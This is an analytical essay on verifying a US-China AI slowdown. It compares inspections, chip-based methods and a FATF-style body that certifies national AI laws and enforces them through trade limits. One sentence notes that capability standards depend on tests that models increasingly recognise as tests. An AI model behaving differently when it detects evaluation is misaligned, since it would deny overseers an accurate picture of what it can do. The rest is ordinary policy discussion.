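Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between two things the parties might want to prove: that chips only run approved models (inference), or that training stays within agreed limits. Verifying limits on training is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. A treaty that relied on inference-only verification would have to ban all training on the monitored chips, including training safer models.

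Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that the methods using chips and attached devices would not be reliable until researchers had solved a long list of problems. The methods still seem unreliable. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey from 1 December by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. Today, a treaty to stop training would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

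Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already argued that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology. Choussat and Khoja go further and think inspectors could supervise companies that continue to operate. This claim is less certain, because it is much easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than that each job in a busy one is permitted. Inspectors could still begin with a few simple rules and take on harder ones as the tools improve.

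### Do secrets leak anyway?

Choussat and Khoja argue that sharing everything with a rival's inspectors would be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because the rival can already get most of it. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. A determined state can also bribe an insider or break into a network.

ChinaTalk's estimate of how much Chinese developers gain by following American ones supports part of this, but much of what the Chinese developers learn does not come from inside the American companies. The American companies are also still ahead, partly because they have better chips and perhaps partly because some of their secrets have not leaked.

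A spy usually gets fragments and can't ask what they mean, but an inspector could ask an engineer why the team abandoned an approach, and the answer might save a competitor months of failed experiments. The argument also undermines the case for having inspectors at all, because if spying revealed everything, a government could use it to check a slowdown.

Some of the most sensitive information concerns national security rather than commerce. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that monitors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even routine statistics might reveal this if an analyst combined them with satellite images and job advertisements, and a government could store the statistics until it had better AI to analyse them.

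How much openness hurt the leader would also depend on how long the agreement lasted. While both sides kept to a limit, a Chinese company that learned an American training method could not use it to exceed the limit. If the agreement collapsed, the company could use everything its government had learned. Each year of inspections would therefore give the leader more to lose from a collapse.

Both governments act as if leaks matter. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American officials have publicised companies' complaints that Chinese developers steal their models, while Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance. Neither government seems likely to accept the whole proposal soon.

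Inspections would expose fewer secrets if inspectors read records on the premises, asked only about computing jobs above a certain size and never received a copy of a model. A War on the Rocks article proposes letting the inspected side confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. The AI Futures Project proposes full access instead. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes its plan: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." That would make inspection simpler, but only for governments that had largely given up trying to beat each other.

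### Missiles, reactors and AI models

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals too, but their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. In *Who Watches?*, a short study by alumni of a youth disarmament programme, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) counted 61 verification mechanisms in two-country agreements. In 58 of them, the parties inspected each other and didn't use an international body. Whole-lab inspection would also have countries inspect each other directly.

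In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. War on the Rocks argues that three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. The number of missing chips that Washington and Beijing could tolerate would be a similar judgement.

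The UN's nuclear agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), offers a second model. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* applies the agency's three main tools to AI. States declare their nuclear sites, the agency keeps accounts of nuclear material, backed by seals and cameras, and inspectors visit, sometimes at short notice. For AI, large data centres would replace nuclear sites and chips would replace uranium.

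The IAEA's experience in Iraq also shows why inspecting declared sites isn't enough. Its inspectors regularly visited those sites in the 1980s, but the country's secret weapons programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider access to places that states had not declared.

The comparison is weakest for software. Inspectors can watch a missile being destroyed and know it is gone, but a company that deletes a model may still have a copy. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* concludes that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor. This is a strong objection to a treaty about who may possess a model, but a weaker objection to a limit on training, because frontier training needs large numbers of chips and inspectors can visit the sites where they are kept.

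Most frontier developers are also private firms. The Soviet state owned its missile factories, so it could open them to inspectors. The US government relies on AI companies' consent even for much less intrusive tests, and would probably need a new law to let Chinese officials into their offices. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows international inspectors into private chemical plants. But unlike a missile base, which had one purpose, a data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency at once. War on the Rocks compares it to a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

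Finally, AI changes much faster than missiles, which stay in service for decades. If the compute used to train a frontier model grows fivefold a year, it would increase 25-fold during two years of negotiation. A treaty would need to let technical staff revise its thresholds without a full renegotiation.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking an AI agreement would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed. It recommends building a first, incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

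### Why the side that is behind might refuse

War on the Rocks suggests that a country behind in AI may welcome monitoring more than the leader does, because monitoring would warn it of the leader's next advance. This argument understates the difficulty of Beijing's position.

Secrecy can be more valuable to the weaker side. Around 1960, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. It had only a handful, and inspectors would have revealed that. Chinese records might likewise show inspectors how many Chinese-made chips work properly and which foreign parts China's factories still need. American officials could use that information to design the next export controls.

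Inspection could also make China easier to attack. Choussat and Khoja write that if either country refused access, the other could still slow it down with export controls, cyberattacks or sabotage of its suppliers. They mean to reassure readers that a slowdown doesn't depend on goodwill, but a Chinese official could see this as a reason not to give Americans a list of data centres.

Technical methods would not necessarily be more welcome in Beijing. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) traces Chinese suspicion of Western verification technology to 2025, when American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, which led to a rebuke of Nvidia. The two countries might have to develop the equipment together, and researchers from both have started to discuss this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song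 and colleagues, 2026) compares methods based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, and considers how to develop tools that both sides trust.

China has also asked for evidence of American good faith. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies. An American law that put independent inspectors into American laboratories would partly meet that demand and test the method before any foreign inspectors arrived.

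Each government would also need people to send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing has many agencies with an interest in AI but no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. Official talks are still at a much earlier stage than inspection. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in mid-November the emergency mechanism for AI incidents was not yet working, and the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

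## A proposal for a standards body that certifies countries

Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs a programme on AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope that the United States and China will soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI. In an essay that Foreign Affairs published in December, he proposes that governments meanwhile create an international body to set safety standards and judge whether each country's laws meet them. The body would ask its members to trade in AI technology only with countries that pass. His proposal relies on the fact that a government can hardly stop foreigners from reading its laws, even if it would never let foreign inspectors read its AI companies' messages. He thinks governments could set up the body within months.

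### From a declaration to a trade limit

Leaders or ministers would found the body with a declaration at a summit. The G7 did this in 1989, when a short paragraph in its summit declaration created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering. A declaration avoids the years that parliaments can take to ratify a treaty, but it is not legally binding, so a later government could leave more easily.

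The members would then adopt common standards. Trager's examples include a ban on models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and a requirement that companies accept outside monitoring and safety tests. Countries would also have to ensure that automated AI research happens only under strict supervision and that somebody can stop it. The body would need to revise its standards quickly after new incidents, as the FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of 11 September 2001.

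Each country would write the standards into its own law, and its own regulators would apply them. The body's reviewers could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents, and would not need to visit the companies. The reviewers would certify the countries that meet the standards and publicly name those that don't.

Countries that failed certification would be penalised through trade. Members could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, Germany could withhold optical equipment, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Countries that complied would get easier access to advanced models,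 computing power and trade deals, according to a Bulgarian summary of the essay, Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*.

Since laws don't show what happens inside a data centre, companies that rent out computing power would look for violations on their own systems and report them, much as banks report suspicious payments. All members would impose the same duty, so a provider that reported a customer would have less reason to fear losing business to a laxer competitor. A worldwide register of computing power might follow.

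### What changed since 2023

Most of these ideas predate the essay. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an "International AI Organization" that would certify countries in much the same way. They left out military and intelligence systems, where they expected slower progress. Two of the paper's 12 authors worked at Microsoft.

| | 2023 paper | 2026 essay |
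|---|---|---|
| Standards | Licences for large training runs, the companies behind them and large data centres | Bans on certain dangerous models, outside tests, control of automated AI research |
| Trade limits | Countries might have to adopt them to be certified | The body would ask members to apply them |
| Most powerful states | Possibly reserved seats for whichever states lead in AI at the time | Permanent seats for the United States and China |
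| Help with compliance | The body could monitor companies for states that lack the staff | Access to models, computing power and trade deals |

The change in the standards is an improvement. The 2023 paper suggested, as examples, licences for training runs above 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations, and a data centre with 1,000 modern chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ in about a month. Those thresholds would now cover many models that are far behind the frontier. A standard based on what a model can do goes out of date more slowly, but it depends on tests that models increasingly recognise as tests.

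In both versions, national regulators supervise their own companies, so foreign officials don't need to see how a model works, which is the main advantage over inspections by a rival. However, Trager and colleagues concede that the standards can reveal secrets. If a company found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the body would need to lower its thresholds, but explaining why would tell competitors that such a method exists. The company's government could recommend the lower thresholds without giving a reason, but other countries would then have less reason to accept them.

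### How banks enforce a list

The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. It evaluates their laws and regulators, and publishes two lists of countries that fall short. Countries on the grey list have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them by set dates. The black list currently consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* explains that the FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for closer checks on business with Myanmar.

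Neither list has legal force of its own. Banks' duties come from national law, and grey-listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer connected with a country. But a bank that mishandles a risky client can face billions in fines and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars. According to Trager, banks therefore often stop doing business with black-listed countries altogether, while grey-listed countries face higher costs and lose investment. This makes the lists powerful even when governments would rather not punish a trading partner.

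Monaco joined the FATF's grey list in June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). The FATF removed it 28 months later, on 30 October 2026, together with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of Congo, after all four had completed their action plans. At the growth rate Epoch AI has found, the computing power used to train a frontier model would increase more than fortyfold in 28 months, so a grey list for AI would need much shorter deadlines.

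Trager considers the FATF very effective at changing how states behave. The 200 commitments and the completed action plans support this for laws and institutions, but the evidence on results is less encouraging. In October the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84% of the outcomes it had assessed in the least developed countries were rated low for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A country can therefore belong to the system for years without working controls. The figure is not evidence that listing fails everywhere, because these countries have the least money and staff.

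Some broader evidence supports linking rules to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. This evidence is not conclusive, because governments may attach such penalties mainly to agreements they already intend to keep.

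### Aircraft and ships

In aviation and shipping, public officials impose the penalties. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 members, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports and publishes the results. The US aviation regulator can bar airlines from American airports if their home country's oversight is inadequate. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the UN agency's standards. The International Maritime Organization audits states similarly, and ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short.

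These bodies also help countries improve. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, the aviation organisation brought in experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train people there. A body for AI would need to do the same, because many governments have nobody who can judge a safety test.

Officials can ground an aircraft, but AI services cross borders without passing a checkpoint. The American order that led to the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June required Anthropic only to suspend foreign nationals' access. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Members that wanted to cut off one listed country would need a more precise way to identify customers.

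### One country's decision to join

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country earns $1 billion a year from trade in AI products and services. Each year, meeting the standards would cost it $300 million and prevent $100 million of damage at home. Its precautions would also protect other countries, but they don't pay for that. Without trade penalties, the country is $200 million a year better off staying out, however many others have joined, because it benefits from their precautions either way.

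Now suppose members stop trading AI with outsiders. The table shows the country's annual gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with staying out when there are no penalties.

| Members' share of the country's AI trade | Stay out | Join and keep trading with everyone | Join and stop trading with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | -100 | -200 | -1,100 |
| 40% | -400 | -200 | -800 |
| 80% | -800 | -200 | -400 |

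If new members may keep trading with outsiders, the country should join once members account for more than 20% of its AI trade. Free riding now carries a penalty, which grows whenever another trading partner joins. But if new members also have to stop trading with outsiders, the threshold is 60%. The stricter rule puts more pressure on outsiders once the group is large, but it makes the group much harder to start.

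However, the stricter rule has the important advantage of making enforcement harder to avoid. Governments usually prefer to leave punishment to others because they lose trade too when they impose it. Trager and colleagues therefore considered requiring countries to put trade limits into national law to be certified. Enforcement would then continue by default, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

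They also warn that a few important markets could set off a cascade of departures by leaving. Suppose other members account for 65% of a member country's AI trade. If a market that accounts for 10% of the country's trade leaves, the members' share falls to 55%, and the country would do better to leave too. It would be safer to begin with the looser rule and add the duty to cut off outsiders once membership is large enough to survive a departure.

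The penalties must also be broad. If members blocked only a fifth of their AI trade with outsiders, staying out would cost the country at most $200 million, the same amount it would lose by joining. A ban on a few sensitive products might hurt individual companies without changing their government's decision.

### Could the others manage without Washington and Beijing?

Trager thinks the body would be worth founding even if neither the United States nor China joined, although the two countries have most of the world's computing power for AI. It would reduce the risks from everyone else, and American and Chinese companies would have to follow its rules to keep their customers and suppliers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf.

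The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control enough of the chip supply chain that if they all stopped deliveries, American companies could not keep expanding their data centres at the present rate, though they could go on using the chips they have. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their security, and nearly all the important suppliers have joined or endorsed Pax Silica, which exists to keep those deliveries moving. South Korea is unlikely to stop selling memory chips to Nvidia over Congress's failure to pass a safety law. A threat to stop deliveries is more believable against China, but export controls already deny it much of what these suppliers could withhold.

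Access to customers is a better source of pressure. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members to open their combined market only to companies that accept pre-release tests and independent audits. An American company could meet those conditions without waiting for Congress.

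Because the body in Trager's scheme certifies countries, a careful American developer could lose the European market if its government failed certification, and Europe would lose many of the best models along with the dangerous ones. European governments would therefore hesitate to carry out a threat to shut out uncertified countries. They could make the threat more credible by exempting companies that let the body examine them directly. The 2023 paper considers monitoring individual companies, but warns that too much of this would make a country's certificate less valuable.

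### Good laws and unsafe practice

In 2026, the United States had a voluntary federal testing process, and California had a binding duty to report critical incidents. That duty may not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. A country could therefore pass a review for having a reporting law even if the law did not cover the kind of incident that had prompted the review.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a safety pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In May, Wagman (2026) had already recommended the FATF as a model for AI. Her argument is persuasive for written rules, which a suspicious rival can read for itself, but it is harder to see from abroad whether a regulator enforces them. The FATF also assesses enforcement, judging countries against 11 outcomes, and Trager and colleagues wanted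 their organisation to do something similar. Reviewers would then depend on the regulator's own records to learn how many tests it had ordered, what they found and whether any developer had changed its plans as a result.

Reports from cloud companies would be a second source, although these companies see less than banks do. A provider knows how much computing power a customer uses and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer's model is learning. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, so they would sometimes have to report their own projects.

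Trager accepts that, without chip tracking and on-site inspection, his body could not match the checks used in nuclear arms control or stop secret state programmes. He sees it as preparation for stricter measures. A single national regulator would make the certifying body's work easier. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy responded with advice on its design. Foreign reviewers could assess one such body far more easily than a mixture of state laws, executive orders and company promises.

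### Poor countries and free models

A country with no AI developer and no large data centre poses little danger from frontier AI, but it could easily fail a review because it has no AI regulator. It might then lose the chips and models it needs for its hospitals and schools. Banks' treatment of listed countries shows how this could happen even if the standards body never intended it. An exporter might refuse every customer in a grey-listed country to avoid the risk of a fine.

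The FATF has tried to limit such harm. It has warned that stricter checks on Myanmar should not interrupt humanitarian aid or the money that migrants send home. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* reports that it also agreed in October to tailor its assessments to countries with little capacity. An AI body could go further and require very little of countries with neither a large data centre nor an AI developer. It could also monitor companies on request, as the 2023 paper suggests, so that a small country could be certified without first building a complete regulator.

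Poor countries would still want a say in the standards. The FATF has 40 members, but about 200 countries and territories apply its rules. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* objects that the Global Partnership on AI requires new members to endorse OECD principles even if they had no part in writing them. Countries that have just joined China's WAICO are unlikely to welcome another set of rules written without them.

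Open-weight models are a harder problem because members can't block a sale when the model is free. They could forbid companies to sell products built on a model from an uncertified country, but this would mostly affect law-abiding firms, since criminals could still download the model. Cloud companies might notice someone misusing a large model on their machines, but they wouldn't see a small one running on a few private computers.

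The only good time to intervene is before release, and that requires the developer's own country to insist on tests. Many of the strongest open-weight models are developed in China, so the body could do little about them without the Chinese government's cooperation.

### What the two powers would gain

Trager would give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but both would still have to meet the standards. He thinks countries in the supply chain and countries with large markets could press both to join, which a purely bilateral deal would not allow. Membership would also make it easier for both to sell AI abroad.

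Permanent seats may be necessary to attract the United States and China, but either could block its own listing if decisions required consensus. The FATF reviews powerful members, and adopted a report on the United States in October 2026, but its black list contains no major financial power. The body Trager proposes would need a rule that a country under review cannot veto the result, and neither Washington nor Beijing would readily accept one.

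The current American administration is unlikely to join soon. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Lagardien, 2026, *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*). The administration also fears losing its lead over China, and that lead may be very small. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, cites a Stanford comparison from March 2026 in which the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one.

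But America would not necessarily lose that lead by testing before release, and according to ChinaTalk, longer delays might even widen it. American companies also need foreign customers, some of whom have doubted American suppliers since the shutdown in June. If Europe, Japan and India seriously threatened to close their markets, those companies would probably become the body's most effective advocates in Washington.

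China has somewhat better reasons to join. It already regulates its AI companies in detail, and would probably pass a review of written law more easily than the United States would. Lee thinks the Chinese government also has strong reasons to control AI that could hack state institutions or cause social disorder, and points to its recent AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. A certificate would help Chinese companies answer foreign doubts about their models. But the main penalty in Trager's scheme is to withhold chips and the machines that make them. If America's allies wrote the standards first and then invited China, Beijing could reasonably see the body as another form of export control.

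Countries may not all need to join one organisation at the start. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that AI's problems were too varied, and relations between states too difficult, for any single global body, and that overlapping institutions were more likely. A small group could begin with two or three standards, such as tests for biological risks and a duty to report incidents, and let its members keep trading with outsiders for the first few years. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to bring a common safety agenda to the Geneva summit in June 2027. The summit could also produce the founding declaration.
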